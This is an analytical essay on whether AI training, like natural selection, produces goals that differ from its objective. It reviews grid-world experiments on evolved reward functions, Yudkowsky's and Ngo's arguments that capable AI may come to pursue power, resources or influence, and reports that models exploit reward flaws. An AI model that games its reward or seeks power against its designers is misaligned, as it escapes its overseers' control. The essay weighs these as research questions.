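𝔼[*G* × ∇θ log π(*a*|*s*) × ∇η θ]

*G* is the task score from the moment the agent took action *a* in state *s* to the end of its life. The middle factor is how a small change in the policy's weights θ would affect the probability of that action. The last factor is how a small change in the reward function would have affected those weights. Together they estimate how a small change in what the agent finds rewarding would affect its success by changing what it learns.

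An agent's life could include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace in full. Zheng and colleagues therefore traced the reward function's effect through five updates at a time and trained another network to estimate the agent's score for the rest of its life. They then compared what the learned reward function rewarded in four small grid worlds.

| World | Same in every life | What varies | What the learned reward favours |
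|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | One hidden goal somewhere in four rooms | Where the goal is | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | Object B is never worth having and C is never harmful | The exact value of each object; A can be very good or very bad | Avoiding B, trying A and C, then going to the better one |
| Key-Box | A key, worth nothing in itself, is needed to open any box | The value of each box, and where everything is | Fetching the key, then finding the best box |
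| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Which of the two is currently good | Going to the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

An episode was one short attempt at the task, and a life consisted of 50 to 5,000 episodes. The policy carried information about the objects' values from one episode to the next only through its training, so the reward network had to keep track of what the agent had already tried.

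Curiosity appeared only where exploring was useful. The bird needed to explore all its life because the worm kept moving. In Empty Rooms, the single goal stayed in one place, so the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found it. Zheng and colleagues also tested two standard hand-designed curiosity rewards, which kept drawing the agent to other places after it had found the goal.

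The key is the closest thing in these experiments to a convergent instrumental goal. It has no value in itself, but the agent needs it to open any box, whichever one turns out to be valuable. In a world with more than three billion possible states, an agent that learned directly from the task's rewards did not learn to open any box. With the learned reward function, agents explored almost as well as possible. The key was useful in every life but hard for an individual to learn about, and it became rewarding to the agent.

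This result gives some support to the shared-ends hypothesis. If many species lived in worlds with keys, they could all come to want keys for their own sake. But the reward was for one recognizable object, while money and influence can take many forms, and none of these worlds contained anything like them.

### Inheriting wants and inheriting behaviour

Zheng and colleagues also compared their method with two existing techniques that pass on a policy. MAML finds starting weights from which a policy can adapt quickly to a new task. RL² takes a network with a memory and trains it over whole lives, so that it learns to explore and adapt without further changes to its weights.

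When nothing about the agent changed, RL² did better than the learned reward function. RL² agents already knew how to get around the grid at birth, whereas an agent that inherited only a reward function had to learn to move first. By the end of its life, that agent performed almost as well as RL², and it did better than MAML.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the reward function on agents that differed from the original ones. In one test on Random ABC, they reversed the controls, so that the action for left moved the agent right and the action for up moved it down, and vice versa. The inherited policies did badly because they had been learned with the old controls. New agents could still learn from the old reward function, since it rewarded reaching the right object regardless of which actions led there. It also worked for agents that could move diagonally, and for Q-learning agents, although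 Zheng and colleagues had trained it with a different learning algorithm. They could not apply the inherited policies to either of these kinds of agent.

This could be one reason why animals inherit drives as well as reflexes. A child's limbs grow, and her legs will differ slightly in length from her mother's, so a fixed sequence of muscle movements for reaching food would soon go wrong. A liking for sweetness would still be useful. The experiment doesn't show that selection favoured drives for this reason, and many animals, including the digging wasp, inherit quite detailed behaviour.

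### Caring about other agents' rewards

A drive may be useful to a group without being useful to the individual that has it. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of 50 agents that played in groups of five. In one game, agents collected apples from a field, which grew only if someone left the field to clean up waste elsewhere. Cleaning earned no reward, so each agent did best if the others cleaned. In another game, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked them too fast.

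Each agent was rewarded for the apples it ate and also received an evolved reward that depended on how well all five players had recently done. Evolution could therefore make an agent enjoy others' success. When agents were grouped at random and each had its own evolved reward, the evolved reward helped only moderately in one game and not at all in the cleaning game, where an agent that enjoyed others' success would clean while selfish agents ate the apples.

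Cooperation evolved under two conditions. In the first, cooperative agents played mostly with each other. In the second, players met at random, but all five had the same evolved reward function, and Wang and colleagues selected reward functions by the group's total score. In the cleaning game, it was enough for agents to find each other's rewards rewarding, while the other game seemed to need a more complex social drive.

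The worlds and the learners were the same throughout, but the drives that evolved depended on how selection worked. So knowing which tasks an agent's ancestors faced is not enough to predict its drives, at least its social ones. The simulation gave every agent the advantage of seeing exactly how much reward the others got.

### How far the results reach

In these tiny worlds, the agents met fewer distinct objects in their whole lives than a human child meets in a morning. The learners were also simple, and they needed help from their reward functions with problems that a person would solve in a minute. The sizes of these effects are therefore not reliable estimates for animals. For example, the bird's reward for exploring was nearly seven times its reward for eating because worms were hard to find and the bird could not starve.

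In most of the experiments, the researchers also chose what a reward could depend on. Singh and colleagues included the term for neglected actions because they expected systematic exploration to help. Their experiment shows that selection would favour such a drive if it were available, but not that selection would produce it. Zheng and colleagues' results are better evidence on this point, because their network received only the agent's history and had to learn what counted as new. But they designed each of the four worlds to call for a particular kind of knowledge.

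The simulated tasks also varied little. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the location of food changed from life to life, but fitness always came from eating. None of the simulations trained agents on tasks as different as farming and law and then checked which drives were useful in all of them. The simulations are therefore a better test of whether selection turns useful means into ends than of how general those ends become.

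Most of these simulations pass on only the reward function. In these simulations, each agent starts life without skills, and its ancestors' experience can shape only what it wants. Wang and colleagues' agents, however, also inherited their policies' weights. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, agents that inherited behaviour did better as long as their bodies stayed the same, so built-in wants may be less useful when policies can also be inherited. The results apply most directly to animals whose young are born with strong likes and dislikes but have to learn almost everything else.

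## What AI researchers infer from the human case

AI researchers who compare training with evolution usually reason from people rather than from simulations. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument of this kind. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* is only about organisms. One of its examples is that nobody whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky later extended the idea to AI, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares renewed the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument goes roughly like this:

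1. Natural selection optimized human ancestors for fitness.
2. It produced people who want other things, which used to go along with fitness.
3. Once people were clever enough to change their circumstances, pursuing those things served fitness less well.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
5. A very capable AI will therefore probably want an assortment of things that went along with reward in training, rather than what its designers had in mind.

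Some critics accept something like the conclusion but think the argument for it is bad, so it is worth testing each premise separately.

### Did selection optimize for fitness?

One objection to premise 1 is that fitness measures how strong selection is, not what it selects for. Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and mostly lets pale ones mate. If each copy of a gene for pale wings leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for dark wings leaves 32.5, the gene for pale wings has higher fitness. But the breeder is selecting for pale wings, and the two numbers only measure how strong that selection is.

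One objection to inferring AI's goals from human evolution is that natural selection favored different traits as the environment changed, so it had no constant target that a mind could have learned to want. English peppered moths, for example, were mostly pale until factory soot blackened the trees. Dark moths then became common because birds had more trouble seeing them, and pale moths returned when the air got cleaner. An engineer who trains a network to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout, so according to this objection, the network should be more likely to do what the engineer selected it to do.

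The biology here is right, but it is less reassuring about AI than it seems. Selection for dark wings in a sooty city is also selection for fitness, since both phrases describe the same process. Animals also evolve rules that raise fitness in every climate, such as growing thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the warm. Nor can the engineer select for one thing only. Rewarding a system for honest-looking answers favours honesty, but it also favours anything else that would have led to the same answers in training, such as a talent for telling people what they expect to hear, and rewarding the same thing throughout doesn't separate the two.

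Selection can also spread a trait without making the species more successful. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. But when every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit, and each may leave fewer offspring than the bushes did. Fitness also depends on passing on heritable traits, which normally requires offspring, though popular versions of premise 1 sometimes treat it as the number of copies of a molecule. By that measure, animals could raise their fitness simply by packing every cell with spare DNA.

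Premise 1 is therefore true in a loose sense, because selection at each step favoured whatever left more descendants than its rivals. That is enough for the argument, since training also favours whatever scores well, regardless of why it does.

### Do people want something else?

The evidence for premise 2 is very good. *Adaptation executors*, a short encyclopedia entry on the idea that organisms carry out adaptations, gives the example of taste. If taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Sperm donation is an even clearer example. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate at every opportunity, but hardly any men do this, even though the recipients would often pay for the shipping.

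But if we judge by the particular traits that selection favoured, rather than by fitness, human wants have lasted remarkably well through farming, cities and computers. For example, parents who cared about their children left more descendants, and most parents still care about their children very much. On this reading, the human case is mildly encouraging, because engineers who train an AI to care about people might expect it to go on caring as it becomes more capable.

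The usual example for premise 3 is that selection gave people a desire for sex, which led to children until contraception broke the connection. This account is too simple, because foragers without modern contraception have also limited their families, sometimes by killing or neglecting newborns. A desire for sex was also never enough to produce grandchildren. People had to want to raise children too, because a baby dies without years of care. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. People in modern cities may be responding to the burden of raising children much as foragers did.

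This weakens the example but doesn't invalidate it. Many rich countries now have too few births to replace their populations, and a band of foragers that stayed below replacement would have died out. People still have far more children than they would if they acted at random, but far fewer than they could. Whether this counts as success depends on the standard. There are billions of humans, which is excellent for a large mammal, and a stronger urge to reproduce might even have led to fewer if it had distracted people from inventing agriculture and medicine, though nobody can test that. But a company would probably not be satisfied with an AI that served the company's aims only as well as people serve reproductive fitness.

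The same wants can lead to very different behaviour. For most of history, nobody tried to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how. People eradicated smallpox in the twentieth century without needing a new drive, since they had always feared death, loved their families and wanted to know how things work. An ancient Greek would have understood why anyone would want to get rid of smallpox, but could not have predicted vaccination campaigns from how Greeks behaved. Similarly, an AI could keep all the wants it had in training and still do things its designers never saw it do.

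### From evolution to training

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the premise critics attack most. Quintin Pope and others argue that gradient descent and natural selection work too differently, since gradient descent adjusts a network directly, whereas selection adjusts genes that then build a brain.

Critics also argued in 2026 that the comparison is no longer useful. Human evolution was a reasonable source of guesses when no capable AI existed, but researchers can now get better evidence by studying trained systems directly. This seems right about present systems. It is less decisive about future ones, which may be much more capable than any that researchers have tested, because evidence from current models also has to be extrapolated to them.

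Defenders of the argument have answered that it never really depended on evolution, and that humans are just a vivid example of a more general point. Good performance in training doesn't by itself reveal how a system works, and systems that work in different ways can behave alike in training and differently afterwards. This is a good reply, but it shows only that an AI might end up with the wrong goals, not how often this would happen or how bad it would be. To justify the "probably" in the argument's conclusion, or the stronger claim that a capable AI will turn against its designers by default, one needs to know what kinds of goals training tends to produce.

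Some critics would rather compare training with learning during one person's lifetime. A brain starts with some built-in rewards, such as sweetness and approval, and adjusts its connections as the person learns. This is more like training a network than natural selection is. The comparison also leads to a different conclusion. A child who gets approval for telling the truth may come to value honesty for its own sake, which is close to what her parents hoped for, even though the reward was approval.

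### Different ends, general ends and shared ends

The argument above is about whether an AI's ends would differ from its training objective. People often conflate this with two other claims, that the ends would be general (useful for many purposes) and that separately trained systems would share them. Any of these can be true without the others. A system that learned from highly rated summaries might come to want short sentences, which differs from the objective but isn't useful for much else. If a company deliberately rewarded curiosity, the system could have a general end that matched its objective. Many animals share a liking for sugar, which is quite a specific end.

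Human evolution most strongly supports the claim that a process can optimize for something without producing a mind that wants it. One clear case is enough to prove this, and humans are one. Specific human drives show it as well as general ones do. Someone who refuses to touch a harmless spider is not maximizing fitness, and neither is someone who spends a fortune to win applause.

#### Whether ends become general

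Humans' specific drives are evidence against the claim that ends become general, while curiosity and perhaps the drive for status are evidence for it. Ngo's argument for general ends relies less on counting drives than on how minds use concepts. According to *AGI safety from first principles*, an agent can have goals about anything it has a concept of, and its goals extend to new situations as its concepts do. An agent that learned in a simulation might apply the same attitudes to the much larger real world. One that was always rewarded for accumulating resources might come to want as many as possible, and one that trained against rivals might keep wanting to beat them.

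The human desire for approval seems to have broadened. Ngo and colleagues observe that people evolved to seek approval from the few people around them, yet many now seek it from millions of strangers on social media or even from future generations. Fame centuries after their deaths would not have benefited our ancestors. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that a broad goal can be simpler to represent than a narrow one. For example, "follow instructions" has fewer conditions than "follow instructions until a certain date", so a network that tends to learn simple things might learn the broader goal.

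In the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo said that intelligence depends on abstraction, and that designers want their systems to abstract freely about everything except the goals they are given. For example, they want a system to see how a small problem resembles a large one, but not to generalize from a small goal to a large one. He thinks this exception becomes less natural as systems get more intelligent, but is unsure whether that already matters at around human level.

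If he is right, the same ability that makes skills general could also make goals broader, which would be a problem for the skills-only hypothesis. But the examples mostly concern the scale of a goal rather than how many purposes it serves. Someone who wants the whole world to admire her poems has a very large but specific goal. She might seek money and influence, but as a way to get her poems read. The stretching of human goals is good evidence that an AI with a modest task in training could end up with large ambitions, but weaker evidence that it would want power or resources for their own sake.

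Ngo also mentioned that some people seek power for its own sake and that an AI might too. If only a minority of people do, then evolution didn't reliably make power a final goal, even though influence was useful to our ancestors for a very long time. However, it is hard to tell how large this minority is.

Ngo thinks an AI system might learn to answer hard scientific questions without developing the habit of pursuing large goals, unless its training also favoured that habit. Understanding the world and trying to change it seem connected to humans because their ancestors needed to act on what they learned. Ngo also told Filan that humans evolved in an environment that made them relatively good at fighting, gathering resources and expanding into new places, and less specialized for mathematics or economics. AI could therefore become better than people at research before it becomes better at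 seeking power, though he doesn't expect this order to offer protection forever.

#### Whether ends are shared

Almost everyone feels hunger, loves their children and cares what others think because people inherit these drives from the same ancestors. The drives people share are therefore not strong evidence that different intelligent systems would have the same goals. Human beings are more like many copies of one trained model, each with its own later experience, than like models that different companies trained on different tasks, and copies of one model would unsurprisingly have the same goals.

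Yudkowsky's argument and Ngo's also imply different things about how similar the goals of differently trained AIs would be. If, as Yudkowsky argues, an AI ends up with an odd assortment of goals that happened to correlate with reward, then two systems with different training should end up with different assortments. Both might seek resources, but as means to different ends. Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb, that training reinforces goals that correlate consistently with reward, suggests more overlap, since resources probably correlate with reward in both cases. So anyone who cites human evolution in support of both views has to say which parts of it support which.

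Some AI researchers think that curiosity and a desire for control over one's surroundings are the simplest human drives, and that any generally capable AI will almost unavoidably have them. Others think people come to want control mostly through reasoning. A curious child learns that some things give her more options, and a child who wants status learns that influence helps her get it, so neither needs a separate drive for control. Both accounts fit human behavior, but they imply different things about AI. Separately trained systems should all want control if it is a built-in drive that every capable mind needs, but if the desire comes from reasoning about other goals, they should lose it whenever control stops serving those goals.

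### How much one lineage can show

A single case proves that something can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens. The relevant number for judging how often is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose someone gives the shared-ends hypothesis a 20% chance for evolved species and the skills-only hypothesis 80%, which is odds of 1 to 4. They think a species would have a strong built-in curiosity with probability 0.8 if shared-ends is true and 0.4 if skills-only is true. Learning that humans have such curiosity multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.4 = 2. The new odds are 2 to 4, which gives shared-ends a probability of 33%.

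Next they learn that chimpanzees, rhesus monkeys, rats and dogs are curious too. If the five species were independent, the ratio would be 2⁵ = 32, and the probability would rise to 89%. But all five are mammals, and could have inherited curiosity from a common ancestor. Let *c* be the probability that another species is curious simply because it inherited the same drive as humans, so that it adds no new information. Otherwise it counts as a fresh case. Each additional curious species then multiplies the odds by

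[*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8] / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.4]

| *c* | Ratio for each additional species | Ratio for all five | Probability of shared ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 | 32 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 2.4 | 37% |
| 1 (one shared origin) | 1 | 2 | 33% |

With *c* at 0.9, four more species raise the probability by only about four percentage points. Counting several drives in one species also adds little. Desires for status, influence and wealth overlap so much in people that they shouldn't count as three separate cases of a general end. Similarly, a supporter of the skills-only hypothesis shouldn't count hunger, thirst and a taste for salt as three independent cases of a specific end.

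Another complication is that people can ask about their evolution only because their lineage became intelligent. If curiosity helps a lineage become intelligent, almost any species able to ask the question would be curious, whichever hypothesis is true. If this raises the two probabilities from 0.8 and 0.4 to, for example, 0.9 and 0.7, the ratio for humans falls from 2 to about 1.3. But this filtering also makes humans a slightly better guide to AI, because companies also keep the systems that turn out to be capable. If capable minds are usually curious because curiosity helped make them capable, the same might be true of some AI systems.

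These calculations are about evolved species, and the step to AI weakens the evidence again. Suppose someone gives the shared-ends hypothesis a 20% chance for AI, and thinks there is a 50% chance that training resembles selection closely enough for humans to be informative. If it does, the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 apply. If not, human curiosity had a probability of 0.6 regardless of what AI is like. The ratio is then

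(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4

and the probability rises from 20% to 26%. Other numbers would give other answers, but the change will be small unless someone is confident both that the human evidence clearly favours one hypothesis and that it carries over to AI.

### Crows and octopuses

The best way to get more independent evidence from biology is to study animals that evolved intelligence separately. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived more than 300 million years ago, and that of humans and octopuses more than 500 million years ago. That second ancestor was probably a small, simple animal without much of a brain, so octopuses presumably evolved most of their abilities, and many of their motives, independently.

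Crows and octopuses investigate unfamiliar objects. If we set *c* at 0.2 for octopuses, again only as an illustration, their curiosity multiplies the odds by 0.84/0.52, or about 1.6. Eleven or twelve more mammals would have about the same effect at *c* = 0.9. Crows should be weaker evidence than octopuses, because many other vertebrates explore too and the habit could be very old.

It is hard to be sure that an octopus is curious in the relevant sense, though, because one that turns over a bottle may just be looking for a crab. Experimenters showed that rats and monkeys would work or give up food for a chance to explore, and a similar test would be more informative about octopuses than watching them handle things. Even a clear result would be evidence about natural selection, not about training. It would change the 1.4 in the last calculation only by making the human evidence less likely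 to be a fluke, and it would not change the 50% chance that training is similar enough to natural selection.

Crows and octopuses provide weaker evidence for the shared-ends hypothesis when the end is something other than curiosity. Crows that store things for later mostly store food, not whatever might be useful. Most octopuses live alone, so a desire for status would do them little good, however intelligent they were. If status is a drive in humans, it probably depends on living in groups as well as on intelligence. An AI's goals could also depend on both its intelligence and its interactions with others. Ngo expects that systems that compete with each other in training may learn to pursue influence in order to win, which gives designers a reason to examine which other systems a system trained with, as well as what it trained on.

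## How gradient descent differs from natural selection

In natural selection, mutations arise at random and helpful ones tend to spread, whereas in gradient descent a computer calculates which way to change each weight. Random mutation can follow a gradient too, so this difference matters less for an AI's goals than the differences in what each process changes and what it keeps.

### Mutation as a way to estimate a gradient

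Let θ stand for a network's weights and *F*(θ) for the score the network earns with them. The gradient of *F* is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how quickly the score would rise if that weight rose slightly. Someone who can't calculate these numbers can estimate them by mutation. They make many copies of the network and add σε to the weights of each copy. Here ε is a fresh set of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the mutations. Then

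∇θ 𝔼[*F*(θ + σε)] = 𝔼[*F*(θ + σε) ε] / σ

The left side is the gradient of the copies' average score. The right side averages the mutations, weighting each by the score of the copy that carried it, and divides by σ.

This works because, for a single weight and small mutations, a copy's score is roughly *F*(θ) + σε*F*′(θ), where *F*′(θ) is the slope. Multiplying by ε/σ gives *F*(θ)ε/σ + ε²*F*′(θ). Averaging over copies leaves only the slope, since ε averages zero and ε² averages one. For example, if the score is −(θ − 3)² and the weight is currently 1, the slope is 4. A copy with the weight at 1.1 scores −3.61, and a copy with the weight at 0.9 scores −4.41, so the formula gives (−3.61 + 4.41)/(2 × 0.1) = 4 without any calculus.

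*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho et al., 2017) trained networks this way to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each mutated copy contributed a single number, its total score. With copies running in parallel on 1,440 CPU cores, the method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. It did better than a standard reinforcement learning method on 23 Atari games and worse on 28, using about the same amount of computation.

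*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a process closer to natural selection. The process mutates one network repeatedly. It keeps any mutation that doesn't increase the network's error, and keeps a mutation that increases the error by Δ*U* with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), where β sets the strength of selection, so very harmful mutations rarely survive. As the mutations get smaller, the network's path approaches gradient descent plus random noise, and the average over many runs approaches gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutations.

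This result applies to the simplest kind of artificial evolution. Whitelam and colleagues exclude schemes in which mutations change the network's structure or populations of networks communicate. Natural selection is more complicated, because DNA is discrete, sexual species shuffle their genes, and an animal's fitness depends on what its neighbours do. But the result shows that replacing a calculated gradient with random mutations doesn't necessarily change the outcome of training.

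Random mutation can improve networks with billions of weights, although researchers long assumed it would be hopeless at that size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune language models, which means training them further after they have learned from a large amount of text, with only 30 mutated copies at each step. On a task that involved combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, a model with three billion weights went from 10% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning method tested reached 32.5%. Starting from a trained model probably helps, since *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that the initial training needs large populations. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes evolution strategies as an attractive alternative to reinforcement learning for fine-tuning.

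The choice of training method may still make some difference to what a network ends up pursuing. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward function unless a penalty was added, while those trained with evolution strategies did not. They think this is because evolution strategies reward a group of similar networks, and a trick that works for one exact setting of the weights may fail for slightly different ones. However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with evolution strategies lose earlier abilities.

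But the mutations acted directly on the weights that produced these language models' behaviour, and each step began from the weights left by the previous one. Natural selection acts on genomes, and each generation has to develop and learn anew. These differences hold whether training uses mutations or exact gradients.

### What each process passes on

Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that in most animal species, everything a generation learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only the genes remain, in slightly different proportions. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each individual makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection takes one step. In gradient descent, by contrast, each batch of examples updates the weights that all the previous batches produced.

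This should make general ends less likely in AI, though nobody has measured whether it does. A young rat has to learn its surroundings from scratch, as its mother did, so a liking for novelty is useful in every generation. A network trained to find the exit in thousands of simulated buildings can store the habit of trying unopened doors first. While looking for an exit, it then explores as a curious animal would, but it doesn't have to value new rooms. In the experiments with learned reward functions, agents that inherited skills did better than agents that inherited only a reward function, as long as their bodies stayed the same.

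*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Colts walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. If two species end up equally competent, but one is 98% competent at birth and the other needs a month to learn, the first will usually outcompete the second. Learning is worth the delay only if it eventually leads to better performance. Humans have an unusually long childhood, so the contrast with training is greater for them than for most animals.

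People also use culture to pass on some of what they learn. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, and that AI has no similar untapped source of progress. He is arguing against the "sharp left turn", the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will suddenly become much more general and that methods for controlling it will then fail.

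A network's weights could store goals as well as habits. If exploring helped in nearly every task, training might find one broad disposition to explore more easily than a separate habit for each task. Training keeps the learned policy, which removes one reason a network would need general goals, but it could still produce them.

### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. Zador compares this with the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying where one connection goes means picking one of 10¹¹ neurons, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.

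| | Bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 0.75 |
| Full list of connections in a human brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 460,000 |
| Weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024, at 16 bits each | 6.5 × 10¹² | 810 |

A list of every connection in a human brain would take up about 600,000 times as much space as the entire human genome. A small worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections can inherit its exact wiring, but a mammal has to inherit rules for growing a brain. Gradient descent has no such limit and can set every weight in a model separately. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about a thousand times as much space as a human genome.

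A tight limit on genome size favours wiring rules that are short and useful in many places. Zador points out that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex are wired quite similarly. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) simulated learning inside an evolutionary loop and found that encoding a network's initial wiring in a much smaller "genome" pushed the network towards simple, reusable circuits. The limit might be useful to animals. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one, so human ancestors could presumably have evolved a larger genome if it had helped.

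This suggests that selection favored general goals more strongly than training does. For example, one instruction to investigate whatever is new takes up much less space than separate instructions for every kind of thing worth investigating.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about honesty and friendship in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website. Human ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve that. The genome had no room for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a network, so an AI could learn to sound like a friend in each situation without caring about anyone. They use this argument to warn that AI won't inherit human kindness by default, but it applies equally to goals we don't want AI to have.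 If a network has room for thousands of specific ways to gather resources, it has less need to value resources for their own sake.

One limit of this argument is that training also favours simple solutions to some extent, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept. A large model can't memorize all its training data, so it has to compress too. Another limit is that short rules can be very specific, such as "swallow what tastes sweet".

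### Access to concepts

A genome would have trouble specifying some goals however much room it had. Alex Turner explains why in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Before an AI is trained, engineers don't know which part of its network will represent trees, or how. So they can't make it value trees by setting up a reward in advance for activity in that part. The same problem applies to genes and a baby's brain. People learn concepts such as death in parts of the brain that probably start out close to random, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects "death" at a fixed location.

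Genes can use signals whose location is predictable, such as those from the tongue or the eye. A circuit connected to the retina could respond to the shape of a cute face and trigger a reward. But Turner infers that no inherited circuit detects when a person is thinking about seeking power, or about their family, or that someone has higher status than they do. If the desire for status is a drive, it would have to work through simpler cues, perhaps other people's smiles, gaze and tone of voice.

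Because brains develop in similar ways, the concept of a person may usually end up in roughly the same place, but Turner replies that people who are blind from birth use some brain areas quite differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would fail in them, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. After a conversation with Ngo, Turner put the probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8%, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of older research on chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called their pecking innate, but other work traced it to movements that chicks make inside the egg.

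A reviewer of Turner's essay objected that the brain's control circuits evolved before its newer areas, which learn partly by predicting signals from the body. Thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for example, can set off the body's fear response. An inherited circuit might therefore start responding to a learned idea without genes having to locate that idea in the brain. Turner thinks some of this probably happens, but he has not seen evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. Genes might also encode a rough template of something, such as a tree, and attach a reward to whichever part of the brain responds most strongly when something matches it. The dispute is about how abstract an inherited drive can be, since genes can clearly specify a drive about snakes more easily than one about influence.

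Unlike natural selection, gradient descent can strengthen the connection between a learned representation and behavior without first locating that representation in the network. If a network represents how many resources it controls, and that representation contributes to choices that earn a reward, the gradient includes a number for every weight connecting the representation to those choices. Training uses these numbers to adjust the weights.

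This is the difference that most favours general ends in AI, and it also weakens the human case as evidence for the skills-only hypothesis. Human ancestors might have benefited from a desire for resources or influence in general, and still not evolved one because their genes had no reliable way to detect either. The shortage of such drives in people would then be better evidence about how brains develop than about whether the drives are useful. Curiosity may be an exception, because a brain can register that something is unfamiliar, or that a prediction has failed, without an inherited concept of the thing.

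In 2026 a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book pointed out that language models can already define reproductive fitness, a concept that took people thousands of years to develop, and that designers can use training to connect such concepts to behaviour. For example, models learn to recognize when a distressed user has an irrational belief and to question it gently. But a network can represent human welfare without having it as a goal.

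### Feedback

Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. This reward carries very little information. If a woman has three children rather than two, the number doesn't show which of her thousands of traits was responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection could learn a handful of bits in total per generation in human ancestors. Gradient descent, by comparison, calculates for every batch of text how a small change in each of billions or trillions of weights would have affected the network's predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that gradient descent learns much more from a thousand batches than selection encodes in a thousand generations.

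A network gets much more feedback than an animal does, which should make general ends less necessary. In the economic models, one reason for built-in wants was that nobody has enough children to learn from. If a network finishes its task late because it collects tools it doesn't need, training can also weaken that particular behaviour within a few batches, whereas a lineage of animals might take many generations to lose a harmful appetite.

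This advantage shrinks when a system learns from long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model might take a thousand steps and receive one score at the end. The gradient still has a number for every weight, but each number is a noisy estimate, because a successful attempt reinforces useless steps along with useful ones. Salimans and colleagues show that, when each action has little relation to the final score, the variance of this estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Evolution strategies use an estimate from mutated weights, whose variance doesn't depend on the number of steps. This is one reason they can compete on long tasks.

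Training on long tasks is somewhat more like natural selection because the system gets little guidance about which of its steps mattered. A liking for things that usually lead to success, such as plentiful resources, could help it as a liking for food helps an animal. Feedback also corrects only what affects the score, so if collecting extra tools takes no time and earns no penalty, training does not discourage it.

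### The comparison with learning in one lifetime

All four differences come from comparing training with the evolution of a species. Pope and Steve Byrnes think this is the wrong comparison. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes compares the genome to the code that programmers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained system. In this comparison, AI development has no equivalent of natural selection, because engineers design the code themselves.

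Byrnes expects people to keep designing the learning algorithms for human-level AI themselves, rather than leave most of the design work to an automated search that produces a complete mind nobody understands. He thinks automated search is the best way to make things that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognizes trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles. Similarly, engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding thousands of machines and keeping the ones that flew best.

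If this is right, an AI's reward function corresponds to human drives, not to fitness. The fact that humans don't want fitness is then weak evidence about whether an AI will want what its training rewards. The closer comparison is between people's values and what felt rewarding as they grew up. Pope adds that someone who grows up in a city learns their values there, from the rewards available there, instead of carrying over values learned on the savannah. They like ice cream because they ate some and enjoyed it. He therefore describes a forager and a city-dweller as two different training runs.

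Pope thinks that to repeat what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to create a learner whose own objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised, which no sensible developer would do. He sees no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI if we understand why human evolution turned out as it did and know that the cause is absent from AI development.

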